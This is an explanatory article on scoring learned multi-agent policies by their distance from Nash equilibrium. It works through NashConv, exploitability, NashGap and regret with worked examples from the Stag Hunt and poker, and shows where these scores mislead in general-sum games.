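# Scoring learned multi-agent policies by their distance from Nash equilibrium in general-sum games with many equilibria

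## Games, equilibria and learned policies

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each program follows a policy, a rule for choosing its next action, and adjusts it in response to rewards. Researchers have trained programs this way to play Go, poker and the video game StarCraft. They often judge the resulting policies by their distance from a Nash equilibrium, a game theory term for a situation in which no participant can do better by changing only its own policy. They measure this distance by calculating how much each participant could gain from such a change. The distance has a clear meaning in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but it is harder to interpret in the many other games that have several equilibria, some better for everyone than others.

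### Games in normal form

The simplest games last a single round. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a game in normal form by a finite set of players and, for each player, a finite set of actions and a payoff function, which assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. All players act at the same time, without seeing the others' choices, and then receive their payoffs. A two-player game can be written as a table of payoffs.

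In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to zero, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not add up to any constant, so players can gain or lose together. Most situations outside board and card games are general-sum, such as a car crash in which both drivers lose.

A policy in a one-round game is just a probability for each action. It is pure if one action has probability 1, and mixed otherwise. A profile is one policy for each player, taken together. Because the players randomise independently, the probability of any combination of actions is the product of the individual probabilities, and player i's expected payoff under a profile π is the average over all combinations:

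uᵢ(π) = Σₐ π₁(a₁) · … · πₙ(aₙ) · uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ)

A best response for player i is a policy that earns i the most when the other players' policies, written π₋ᵢ, are held fixed. A player may have several best responses. The payoff of a mixed policy is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions, so a mixed policy never earns more than the best single action, and it is a best response only if all the actions it uses earn the same payoff.

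A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's policy is a best response to the others, meaning that uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(π) for every player i and every alternative policy πᵢ′. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game in normal form has at least one equilibrium if players can randomize over their actions. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action a third of the time. The definition only rules out gains from one player changing policy alone, so a profile can be an equilibrium even if all the players would be better off changing together.

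### The Stag Hunt

The running example is a small game of this kind. It comes from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* about hunters who must all stay at their posts to catch a deer, and who run off when a hare comes within reach. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) gives two hunters who go after the stag together a payoff of 4 each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0, and one who goes after a hare gets 3, whatever the other hunter does.

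| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 (other gets 4) | 0 (other gets 3) |
| Hunt hare | 3 (other gets 0) | 3 (other gets 3) |

Suppose the other hunter goes for the stag with probability q. Hunting stag then earns 4q on average and hunting hare earns 3, so stag is the better choice when q is above 3/4, hare is better when q is below 3/4, and at exactly 3/4 the two tie. The equilibria follow:

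- Both hunt stag. Each gets 4 and would get 3 by switching.
- Both hunt hare. Each gets 3 and would get 0 by switching.
- Both hunt stag with probability 3/4. Each is indifferent between the two actions, so neither can gain, and each gets 3 on average.

There are no other equilibria. If one hunter's policy is pure, the partner's only best response is to do the same. A hunter who mixes must be indifferent between stag and hare, so the partner must hunt stag with probability 3/4, and by the same reasoning so must the hunter. In the mixed equilibrium, the hunters do no better on average than if they hunted hare, even though they mostly hunt stag. They catch the stag together 9 times in 16, but 6 times in 16 one of them hunts it alone and fails, and those failures cancel the whole advantage over hunting hare.

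Skyrms points out that a hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so considers stag and hare equally likely, would hunt hare. Hare yields 3 for certain and stag yields an expected 2, so a hunter needs some trust in the other to hunt stag.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees the best possible worst-case result against any opponent (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019, *OpenSpiel*). For example, someone who plays rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each cannot lose on average to anybody. An equilibrium policy in a general-sum game can lack this guarantee. Hunting stag is an equilibrium policy in the stag hunt, but it earns 0 against a hare hunter, when hunting hare would have earned 3. It is a good policy only if the partner is playing the same equilibrium.

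### Sequential games with hidden information

Most games of interest have many moves, and players often cannot see everything. Kuhn poker is a standard small example. Two players each put one chip into the pot and receive one card from a deck of a Jack, a Queen and a King. The first player checks or bets one more chip. If the first player checks, the second can bet or also check, in which case they compare cards. After a bet, the other player must match it or fold.

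Game theorists draw such a game as a tree, called the extensive form, in which each point is a history of everything that has happened so far, including the deal. A player cannot always tell histories apart. For example, a player who holds the Queen and has just seen a check does not know whether the opponent has the Jack or the King. Histories that a player cannot tell apart form one information state. A policy in a sequential game gives a probability for each legal action at every information state.

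The rest of the definitions can stay the same, because any sequential game has an equivalent in normal form. Each action in the normal form is a deterministic policy, a complete plan that specifies the player's choice at every information state. In Kuhn poker a player has six information states with two choices at each, so there are 2⁶ = 64 plans, and the table is 64 by 64. The table is exponentially larger than the game tree, so most algorithms have to work on the sequential game directly, as Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) note in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.

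### Learning methods

Large games have too many information states to list action probabilities for each one, so the policy is usually a neural network that maps what the player has observed to action probabilities. Training adjusts the network's weights. Much of the research uses four families of training methods.

- In self-play, a learner trains against copies of itself, often including earlier versions. The program AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way.
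- Regret minimisation starts from the question of how much more a player would have earned over past rounds with the best single fixed policy, and adjusts play so that this shortfall, averaged over rounds, shrinks towards zero. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the variant behind much of the progress in computer poker, does so separately at every information state.
- Policy-gradient methods estimate from sampled play how a small change in the weights would affect the player's expected payoff, and take a step in the direction that raises it. In the simplest multi-agent version every player does this at once and treats the others as part of the environment.
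- Population methods keep a growing set of policies for each player. In policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced, each cycle estimates the payoffs among the existing policies, chooses a mixture of them, trains an approximate best response to that mixture, and adds it to the set.

The strongest guarantees for these methods concern two-player zero-sum games. In general-sum games, self-play can cycle, and simultaneous gradient steps may not converge even with two players and two actions. Murphy reports a theorem that if they do converge in such a game, in the limit of very small steps, they converge to a Nash equilibrium, but this does not determine which one.

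### Seeds and starting points

A training run uses random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting number called the seed. *DICE* (2026), a paper on coordination among language-model agents, gives a typical list of what the seed controls: the initial weights, the shuffling of the training data, and the sampling of rollouts, or trial plays. The number itself has no significance. Researchers train the same method several times with different seeds to see how much of a result was luck. They commonly call the runs seeds too, so "five seeds" means five runs.

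In a game with several equilibria, chance can determine where a learning run ends up. In the Stag Hunt, suppose the two hunters hunt stag with probabilities p and q. The first hunter's expected payoff is 4pq + 3(1 − p), which changes with p at the rate 4q − 3. Gradient learning therefore raises p when q is above 3/4 and lowers it otherwise. The same holds for q with the roles exchanged. If both probabilities start below 3/4, both fall, which makes stag hunting still less attractive to each hunter, until both hunt only hare.

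With starting probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, that happens in at least 9 runs out of 16. So policy gradients can reach the stag equilibrium at most 7 times in 16. This is an instance of a theorem that Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved for Stag Hunts in general. Let ε be the advantage of stag over hare when the partner hunts stag, divided by the advantage of hare over stag when the partner hunts hare. If ε is below 1, the probability of reaching the stag equilibrium is at most

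(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²).

Here ε is (4 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 1/3, which gives 7/16. The true figure is lower. With very small steps, p and q move closer together while their sum moves away from 3/2, rising if it started above 3/2 and falling if it started below. Both players therefore end up hunting stag exactly when their starting probabilities add up to more than 3/2, which is true of only one random start in eight. The mixed equilibrium is on the line p + q = 3/2, and almost no run stays there.

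Experiments with practical algorithms show the same dependence. Tang and colleagues ran proximal policy optimisation, a popular policy-gradient method, on harsher Stag Hunts in which a lone stag hunter loses between 5 and 100 points, with ten seeds for each version. Their bound falls from about 27% to 2% over that range, and the runs rarely reached the stag equilibrium, less often as the penalty grew. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary policy gradients on their own version of the game, and 27 of 100 seeds reached the cooperative equilibrium. They describe the general problem using basins of attraction, the regions of starting points from which learning converges to a given equilibrium. Existing theorems guarantee convergence for a run that starts close enough to a stable equilibrium,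 but do not determine which basin an arbitrary start lies in.

### Why reward is not enough

When a program learns alone in a fixed environment, its average reward is enough to measure how well it does. When several programs learn together, each one's reward depends on all of their policies. In a stag hunt, for example, a player who earns 4 has not shown more skill than one who earns 0, because the two may have the same policy but different partners. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues conclude that the quality of a player's strategy cannot be assessed independently of the other players' strategies.

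Rewards during self-play can reveal nothing about how close a policy is to equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, two copies of a program that always plays rock earn 0 on average, as do two copies of the equilibrium policy, which plays each move with probability one-third. Yet anyone who plays paper beats the first program every time. High rewards do not indicate an equilibrium either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Murphy's payoffs, two suspects who stay silent get −1 each, but either could get 0 by betraying the other. The only equilibrium is mutual betrayal, which gives them −3 each.

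One remedy is to test every program against the same fixed opponents, but then the ranking depends on the choice of opponents. In Leduc poker, a game with a six-card deck, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues compared their population methods with neural fictitious self-play, which trains best responses to the opponents' average past behaviour. The population methods won more against a fixed panel of a random player and two versions of a strategy from counterfactual regret minimisation, but neural fictitious self-play ended up closer to equilibrium. They suggest that neural fictitious self-play was learning to play safely while the population methods were learning to take advantage of weak opponents, and which of these is better depends on the opponents a program will face.

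Scores based on best responses do not use the panel. For each player, researchers compute the deviation gain, the amount that player would gain by switching alone to a best response. If both hunters in the Stag Hunt choose stag half the time, each earns 2.5 on average and could earn 3 by always hunting hare, so each has a deviation gain of 0.5. NashConv, a common score of this type, is the sum of the gains over all players, which is 1 here. It is zero exactly when the profile is a Nash equilibrium, so it is zero both when the hunters always choose stag and get 4 each and when they always choose hare and get 3 each.

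## How NashConv, exploitability and regret are defined

Scores based on best responses all start from the players' deviation gains. They differ in how they combine these gains into one number.

### Three ways to combine the gains

In a profile π, player i's deviation gain is

δᵢ(π) = max over πᵢ′ of uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π).

The first term is the payoff of a best response while everyone else's policy stays the same, and the second is what player i earns now. The gain is never negative, because player i could always keep its current policy, and it is zero exactly when that policy is already a best response. A game with n players has n gains, and there are three common ways to combine them:

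- NashConv is the sum, δ₁(π) + … + δₙ(π).
- NashGap is the largest of the gains.
- Exploitability is the average, NashConv divided by n.

Since no gain is negative, each of these numbers can be zero only if every gain is zero, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. So all three scores are zero at equilibria and nowhere else. For any other profile,

Exploitability ≤ NashGap ≤ NashConv ≤ n × NashGap.

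Exploitability, the average of the players' gains, is NashConv, their sum, divided by the number of players. NashGap, the largest gain, can be anywhere from the average to the sum. For example, if the gains in a four-player game are 0.4, 0, 0 and 0, NashConv and NashGap are both 0.4 and exploitability is 0.1. If every player instead has a gain of 0.1, NashConv and exploitability are unchanged, but NashGap is 0.1.

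NashGap is the smallest ε for which a profile is an ε-equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. By the inequalities above, a profile with a NashConv of ε is always an ε-equilibrium. A profile with an exploitability of ε is only guaranteed to be an nε-equilibrium, because one player may account for all of the total gain, nε.

### Scores in the Stag Hunt

Suppose both hunters hunt stag with the same probability p. Each earns 4p² + 3(1 − p) on average. A hunter who switched to always hunting stag would earn 4p, and one who switched to always hunting hare would earn 3, so the deviation gain is

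- p(3 − 4p) if p is at most 3/4, when hare is the best response, and
- (1 − p)(4p − 3) if p is at least 3/4, when stag is.

In both cases, the gain is the probability of choosing the worse action times how much worse it is. The hunters' gains are equal, so NashGap and exploitability both equal one hunter's gain, and NashConv is twice that.

| p | Payoff to each | Best-response payoff | Deviation gain | NashConv |
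|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.375 | 2.4375 | 3 | 0.5625 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.875 | 3.4375 | 3.5 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 3.54 | 3.6 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

As play moves from the hare equilibrium to the better stag equilibrium, the score rises from zero to 1.125, falls to zero at the mixed equilibrium, rises to 0.125 and then falls to zero again. Two hunters at p = 0.9 have a worse score than two who always hunt hare, although they earn 3.54 each instead of 3.

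NashConv can also rise as the hunters move toward the worse equilibrium. If both start at p = 0.5, gradient learning lowers p until they hunt only hare. NashConv starts at 1, peaks at p = 3/8, and then falls to zero.

### The name NashConv and the word "exploitability"

The sum of gains predates the name NashConv. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) equates the sum with the Nikaido-Isoda function, which dates from the 1950s. Lanctot and colleagues called it NashConv in 2017, in the paper that introduced policy-space response oracles. They used it to score policies for Leduc poker and described it as a common measure in poker research, called exploitability in the two-player setting.

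The new name spread through OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games and learning algorithms. In the 2019 paper presenting the library, Lanctot and colleagues called the sum NashConv. They now defined exploitability, for two-player games with a constant total payoff, as NashConv divided by the number of players.

In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) call OpenSpiel the standard library for deep reinforcement learning in games with hidden information. According to *open_spiel Documentation* (2026), the library supports general-sum games and has built-in functions for computing exploitability. MALib, another library for multi-agent learning, has a function that takes an OpenSpiel game and returns both NashConv and the improvement available to each player. A reader can calculate NashConv, exploitability and regret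 from the individual improvements.

Recent papers use "exploitability" for all three:

- The sum: Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, a method for games with continuous actions, and the survey by Li and colleagues.
- The maximum: Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2026), in *Nash without Numbers*, and Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*.
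- The average: Rudolph and colleagues; Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization*; and Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*.

Some researchers use different definitions in different papers. Sandholm uses the sum in one paper and the average in another, and Marc Lanctot has co-authored papers with each of the three definitions.

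The survey defines exploitability as the sum of the players' gains from deviating, so a profile with exploitability ε is an ε-equilibrium. Kim and Sandholm use the average gain, and note that a profile with exploitability ε is a 2ε-equilibrium. Both statements are correct for two players.

Comparing exploitability figures can rank methods in the wrong order if one paper averages over players and another sums. Suppose one paper reports an exploitability of 0.05 in a six-player game, averaged over players, and another reports 0.2, summed over players. The NashConv figures are 0.3 and 0.2, so the second method is closer to equilibrium even though its published figure is four times as large.

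Walton and Lisy (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, faced this problem when they re-ran OpenSpiel's algorithms to check them against the original publications. Some results were in exploitability and others in NashConv, and poker results could also be in thousandths of a blind (a compulsory bet) per hand. They converted all the results to the average before comparing them.

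No fixed factor converts the sum of the players' gains into the maximum, so two methods can tie on one and differ on the other. In three-player Kuhn poker with a five-card deck, Ganzfried compared fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly best-responds to the others' average past behaviour, with a new method that adjusts all the policies in small steps to reduce the gains. The largest gain was similar under both methods, but the sum was much smaller under the new one, so the other players were closer to a best response.

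The new method minimises the sum of the players' gains, even though Ganzfried judges the results mainly by the largest gain. The largest gain has a kink wherever the player with the most to gain changes, which makes it harder to reduce in small steps. After 20,000 steps, the largest gain was 0.0016 when minimising the sum and 0.0236 when minimising the largest gain directly.

### Payoff scale

A deviation gain is an amount of payoff, not a distance between policies, so its size depends on the units. Counting payoffs in cents instead of dollars makes every score 100 times as large. But as Gemp and colleagues note, multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change the equilibria.

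In a general-sum game, each player's payoffs can be scaled separately, and the choice of scales can determine which of two profiles has the lower NashConv. Suppose the two players' gains are 0.3 and 0 in one profile, and 0 and 0.4 in another. The first profile has the lower NashConv. Multiplying the first player's payoffs by 10 changes the NashConv values to 3 and 0.4, which reverses the order even though the game's equilibria stay the same. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because both players' payoffs must be scaled by the same factor to keep summing to zero.

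Adding a payment that depends only on what the other players do does not change a player's deviation gains. Suppose each hunter in the Stag Hunt receives a bonus of 5 whenever the other one hunts hare. Hunting hare together is now worth 8 to each hunter, and hunting stag together is still worth 4. But hunters cannot change their own bonus by switching actions, so every profile has the same deviation gains as before.

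The usual normalisation subtracts a player's lowest possible payoff and divides by the range, so that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues include this step in their survey's definition of an approximate equilibrium. No gain can then exceed 1, so NashConv cannot exceed n. In the Stag Hunt the range is 4, so the NashConv of 1 at p = 0.5 becomes 0.25.

Dividing exploitability by a game's payoff range can change which result looks better. Li, Schultz and colleagues used a language model to write search programs for games, and the best versions reached an exploitability of 0.91 in Leduc poker and 0.47 in Liar's dice, a bluffing game. In OpenSpiel, a player can win or lose up to 13 chips in Leduc poker and 1 point in Liar's dice, so the payoff ranges are 26 and 2. Exploitability is therefore about 3.5% of the range in Leduc poker and 24% in Liar's dice.

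Dividing by the range also has a weakness, since one extreme outcome that almost never occurs widens the range and makes every score look small. Another option is to show a familiar policy's score on the same scale. Li, Schultz and colleagues plotted unnormalised exploitability next to the values for uniformly random play and 100 iterations of counterfactual regret minimisation.

### What the score means in two-player zero-sum games

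A two-player zero-sum game has a value, v. Player 1 has a policy that earns at least v on average against any opponent, and player 2 has a policy that keeps player 1 from earning more than v on average. In Kuhn poker, v is −1/18 of a chip per hand, so even an equilibrium policy loses slightly on average as player 1.

Traditionally, as Ganzfried explains, exploitability belonged to a single policy in such a game. It was the amount by which the policy falls short of the value against the worst possible opponent. For the two players, these shortfalls are

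e₁ = v − min over π₂′ of u₁(π₁, π₂′)

e₂ = max over π₁′ of u₁(π₁′, π₂) − v.

NashConv is the sum of the two shortfalls, which takes three steps to show:

1. By definition, NashConv is the most player 1 could earn against π₂, plus the most player 2 could earn against π₁, minus what the two earn now.
2. What they earn now adds up to zero, so it drops out. Player 2 earns the most against π₁ exactly when player 1 earns the least. NashConv is therefore max u₁(π₁′, π₂) − min u₁(π₁, π₂′).
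3. Adding and subtracting v turns this into e₂ + e₁.

Rudolph and colleagues describe half of this sum as the average winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays half the games in each seat. If it is zero, no opponent who alternates seats can do better than break even against the policies. They add that in complex games, policies with low but positive exploitability also tend to win reliably in practice.

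Each shortfall depends on only one policy, so a researcher can rate that policy without choosing an opponent for it. A player's deviation gain, by contrast, can come from a flaw in the other player's policy. If player 1 plays rock, paper and scissors equally often and player 2 always plays rock, player 1's deviation gain is 1, from switching to paper, and player 2's is 0, even though player 2's policy is the one an opponent can beat.

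For the same reason, the largest gain does not measure the worst case exactly. If player 1 always plays rock and player 2 always plays scissors, each policy loses 1 to its worst opponent, so both shortfalls are 1. Player 1 already wins every round, so its gain is 0. Player 2 could go from −1 to 1 by switching to paper, a gain of 2. The gains and the shortfalls both sum to 2, but the largest gain is 2 and the largest shortfall is 1.

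### Why the guarantee fails in general-sum games

In a general-sum game, the first step still holds because it only restates the definition, but the other two fail. The second fails because the players' current payoffs no longer cancel and because player 2's best response need not be the policy that hurts player 1 the most. The third fails because different equilibria can give the same player different payoffs, so no single number can replace v.

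When both hunters always hunt stag, for example, NashConv is 0, yet the first hunter would lose 4 if the second switched to hare. The score leaves out this possible loss because a deviation gain includes only what a player could win by switching, and the second hunter would lose 1 by switching. Always hunting stag guarantees the first hunter 3 less than always hunting hare.

A positive score does not necessarily mean that anyone is at risk. At p = 0.9, each hunter's best response is to hunt stag every time, for a gain of 0.06. If one hunter does so, the other's payoff rises from 3.54 to 3.9, so the "exploited" hunter gains six times as much as the one who switched.

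The guarantee also fails in zero-sum games with three or more players. Any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who makes no choices and receives minus the sum of the others' payoffs. The first two players can gain as much by changing their policies as before, and the third can gain nothing, so the score gives no more of a worst-case guarantee than it did in the original game. In all these games, the score measures how much the players could gain by changing their own policies, not how much others could make them lose.

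### Regret over a sequence of rounds

Some researchers call the deviation gain a regret, or "immediate" regret, as Gemp and colleagues note. External regret is a different quantity, because it belongs to a sequence of rounds. If the players use the profile πᵗ in round t, player i's external regret after T rounds is

Rᵢ(T) = max over πᵢ′ of Σₜ uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢᵗ) − Σₜ uᵢ(πᵗ).

The first sum is what player i would have earned by using the best single policy in every round against the policies the others played. The regret per round equals the deviation gain if the profile never changes, but otherwise the two can be very different. External regret can even be negative, because a player who adapts can earn more than any fixed policy would have.

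External regret is closely related to two weaker kinds of equilibrium, which allow the players' actions to depend on one another. Imagine a mediator who draws a combination of actions from a joint distribution μ and privately tells each player which action to take. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and use a fixed policy. It is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by changing its action after hearing the recommendation. The corresponding gaps for player i are

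- coarse correlated gap: max over πᵢ′ of E[uᵢ(πᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] − E[uᵢ(a)]
- correlated gap: max over φ of E[uᵢ(φ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ)] − E[uᵢ(a)].

Here E is the average over combinations a drawn from μ, and φ is any rule that replaces each recommended action with an action of the player's choice. One such rule replaces every recommendation with the same action, so the correlated gap is at least as large as the coarse one. If the players randomise independently, a recommendation contains no information about what the others will do, and both gaps equal the deviation gain.

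Let μ be the distribution of play over T rounds, with each round weighted equally. Player i's coarse correlated gap is then its external regret divided by T. If every player's average regret approaches zero, μ therefore approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Kim and Sandholm note that in two-player zero-sum games, the players' average policies also approach a Nash equilibrium.

Two simple patterns of play show how much the scores can differ. In the first, two hunters alternate between both hunting stag and both hunting hare. In the second, two rock-paper-scissors players both play rock, then paper, then scissors, and repeat.

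| | Alternating hunters | Rock-paper-scissors cycle |
|---|---|---|
| NashConv in each round | 0 | 2 |
| External regret per round, each player | −0.5 | 0 |
| Correlated gap, each player | 0 | 1 |
| NashConv of the average policies | 1 | 0 |

The hunters are at an equilibrium in every round and each earn 3.5 on average. The best fixed policy against the partner's alternation is to hunt hare, which earns 3, so the regret is −0.5. But if each hunter chose independently, hunting stag half the time, they would often fail to coordinate, and NashConv would be 1.

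In the rock-paper-scissors cycle, every round is a draw that either player could have won by switching. No fixed action would have done better over the whole cycle, so the regret is zero. The pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who is told to play rock knows that the other will also play rock and can switch to paper. The players' average policies form the game's Nash equilibrium, so their NashConv is zero.

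Low regret therefore implies that the average policies have a low NashConv in a two-player zero-sum game, but not in a general-sum game. The hunters, for example, have negative regret, but their average policies have a NashConv of 1.

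## Why a low score does not mean an equilibrium is nearby

"Distance from equilibrium" can mean payoff distance or strategy distance. Payoff distance, which NashConv, NashGap and exploitability measure, is how much the players could gain by switching strategies. Strategy distance is how far the players' probabilities are from those of the nearest equilibrium. A profile can be close to equilibrium by one measure and far from it by the other.

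To measure strategy distance, Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues, in *On Nash-Equilibria of Approximation-Stable Games*, use the variation distance between two policies q and q′:

d(q, q′) = ½ Σₐ |q(a) − q′(a)|

The distance between two policies is the amount of probability that has to move between actions to turn one policy into the other. The distance between two profiles is the largest distance between any one player's policies in the two profiles, so it lies between 0 and 1. Two hunters who each hunt stag with probability 0.9 are at distance 0.1 from the stag equilibrium.

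### A low score far from the only equilibrium

In the following game, the row player chooses Up or Down and the column player chooses Left or Right. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 1.01, 1 | 500, 500 |

Down always earns the row player more than Up, with 1.01 instead of 1 against Left and 500 instead of 0 against Right. The row player therefore plays Down in every equilibrium. Against Down, the column player gets 500 from Right and 1 from Left, so Down-Right is the only equilibrium.

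At Up-Left, the row player could gain 0.01 by switching to Down, and the column player would lose 1 by switching to Right, so NashConv is 0.01. Yet each player earns 1 instead of 500, and the strategy distance to the equilibrium is 1, the largest possible. The usual normalisation, which divides by the payoff range of 500, reduces the score to 0.00002.

The example comes from Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook *Multiagent Systems* (2009), where the payoff of 1.01 is written as 1 + ε/2. They explain that a low score limits what the row player can gain by switching, but not what the column player could gain afterwards. In this example, the column player can gain 499 once the row player has moved to Down. Murphy gives another game with a single equilibrium, in which a second pair of actions is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 1 but has very different rewards from the equilibrium.

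The example also works without a huge payoff. If both 500s become 2s, Down-Right is still the only equilibrium and Up-Left still has a NashConv of 0.01. The column player prefers Left until the row player chooses Down more than half the time. If the column player stays with Left, NashConv remains between 0.005 and 0.01 as the row player's probability of choosing Down rises from 0 to one half.

A learning run can spend a long time there. Suppose both players start at Up-Left and adjust their probabilities by gradient steps of size 0.01. The row player's probability of choosing Down rises by only 0.0001 per step, so the column player does not start to move for 5,000 steps. A researcher who stopped the run during those steps would see a low, steady score. Once the column player starts to move, NashConv rises above 0.5 before falling to zero at the equilibrium. With the original payoff of 500,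 the column player starts to move after only 20 steps.

If a program learning alone could gain little by changing its policy, it is earning nearly as much as it could. A low NashConv gives a similar assurance in two-player zero-sum games, but not in general-sum games.

Approximate equilibria can still be useful predictions of behaviour. Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that many people find it convincing that players would ignore a small enough gain. If changing policy lowered the row player's payoff by more than 0.01, Up-Left could last. But the row player might also reason that the column player will expect Down, because Down is always better for the row player, and will respond with Right. Playing Down would then gain the row player much more than 0.01.

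### A high score next to an equilibrium

A profile can also have a high score when it is very close to an equilibrium. Suppose the players of the original game aim for Down-Right but each chooses the wrong action 1% of the time. The strategy distance is only 0.01. The row player could gain 4.95 by always playing Down, and the column player could gain 4.94 by always playing Right, so NashConv is 9.89. That is 989 times the score of Up-Left, although these players earn about 490 each.

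The score has an upper limit near an equilibrium. Suppose there are n players, each player's payoffs lie in a range of width M, and every player's policy is within distance α of its equilibrium policy.

1. Moving a probability of α in one player's policy changes anyone's expected payoff by at most Mα.
2. All n policies may have moved, so player i now earns at most nMα less than at the equilibrium.
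3. No alternative policy earns player i more than the equilibrium payoff when the others play their equilibrium policies. The n − 1 others may have moved, so an alternative can now earn at most (n − 1)Mα more than that payoff.

Adding the two amounts gives

δᵢ(π) ≤ (2n − 1)Mα.

This is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast one quantity can change as another does. For two players with payoffs between 0 and 1, it becomes 3α, as Awasthi and colleagues state. In the example above, the bound on each player's gain is 15.

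The bound means that a small strategy distance implies a small gain, once the payoff range is taken into account, but Up-Left shows that the converse is false. Blum, Shelton and Koller (2006), in *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*, warn that finding an ε-equilibrium is therefore not necessarily a step towards finding an exact one. Their method alters the game to make it easy to solve, then follows an equilibrium while gradually undoing the alteration.

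### How low the score has to be

In any one finite game, a low enough score does guarantee that an equilibrium is nearby. For any distance δ > 0, the profiles at least δ from every equilibrium form a closed and bounded set. NashConv changes continuously with the probabilities and is positive everywhere on this set, so if the set is not empty, NashConv has a positive minimum there. Any profile that scores below that minimum is within δ of an equilibrium.

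This argument proves that a threshold exists but does not give its value. In the 500-payoff game, any profile with a NashConv below 0.00998 is within about 0.00002 of Down-Right. Scores of 0.0100 and 0.0099 can therefore belong to profiles at opposite corners of the game, and a researcher could not tell this from the scores alone.

How small ε must be to guarantee a nearby equilibrium depends heavily on the number of players. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010) proved in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* that in two-player games, the number of digits needed to write down a sufficient ε grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the precision required. With three or more players, an ε-equilibrium can be at distance almost 1 from the only equilibrium even when ε is doubly exponentially small, meaning 1 divided by 2 to a power that is itself exponential in the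 size of the game.

The difference arises partly from multiplication. With two players, an action's payoff is a weighted sum of the opponent's probabilities, but with three it can include products of the other two players' probabilities. A game can therefore be built whose equilibrium depends on repeated multiplication. Squaring one half ten times gives less than 10⁻³⁰⁸, whereas Shoham and Leyton-Brown put the typical precision of computer arithmetic at around 10⁻¹⁶, so even methods meant to find exact equilibria usually find only ε-equilibria with an ε of about that size. In the worst case, a score that a computer rounds to zero would give no information about how far the strategies are from an equilibrium.

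Etessami and Yannakakis compare this to a physical system that is only slightly off balance but far from any equilibrium. They also show that finding strategies near an equilibrium is computationally harder than finding strategies from which no player can gain much by switching. The second problem is already hard in the worst case (PPAD-complete). But with three or more players, estimating even one probability in an equilibrium to within any fixed error below one half is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which asks whether the square roots of a list of whole numbers add up to more than a given whole number. When they wrote, computer scientists had been trying since the 1970s to show that this problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

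The result holds even for games with only one equilibrium, so the difficulty does not come from having to choose among several. A computer also cannot always write the answer down exactly. Every two-player game with rational payoffs has an equilibrium with rational probabilities, but some three-player games with rational payoffs do not. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) mentions a simple three-player poker game whose only equilibrium has irrational probabilities.

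These worst-case results show that no general rule can convert a score into a strategy distance. They do not show that the games researchers usually train on behave like the worst cases.

### Games in which the two distances agree

Awasthi and colleagues studied two-player games in which a small gain from deviating does imply a small distance from equilibrium in strategy space. They call a game (ε, Δ)-approximation stable if all of its ε-equilibria are within distance Δ of a single equilibrium. They wanted to predict play, which in such a game should stay near the equilibrium even if the players respond only approximately or the payoff table is slightly wrong.

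Several simple games are stable in this sense when payoffs lie between 0 and 1:

- If each player has an action that is better by 1 whatever the other does, every ε-equilibrium is within ε of the equilibrium.
- In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, a profile at distance Δ from equilibrium gives somebody a gain of at least Δ(1 + 2Δ)/(1 + 4Δ). A NashGap of 0.1 therefore means that the equilibrium is within about 0.12.
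- In rock-paper-scissors, Δ is 4ε for any ε up to 1/6, so a NashGap of 0.05 means that the equilibrium is within 0.2.

We can rarely guarantee that the strategy distance is smaller than the gain. If a player in an equilibrium moves probability α to an action they weren't using, the new profile is α away from that equilibrium, but no player can gain more than α by deviating. Δ must therefore be at least ε in any game that has an equilibrium where some player leaves an action unused.

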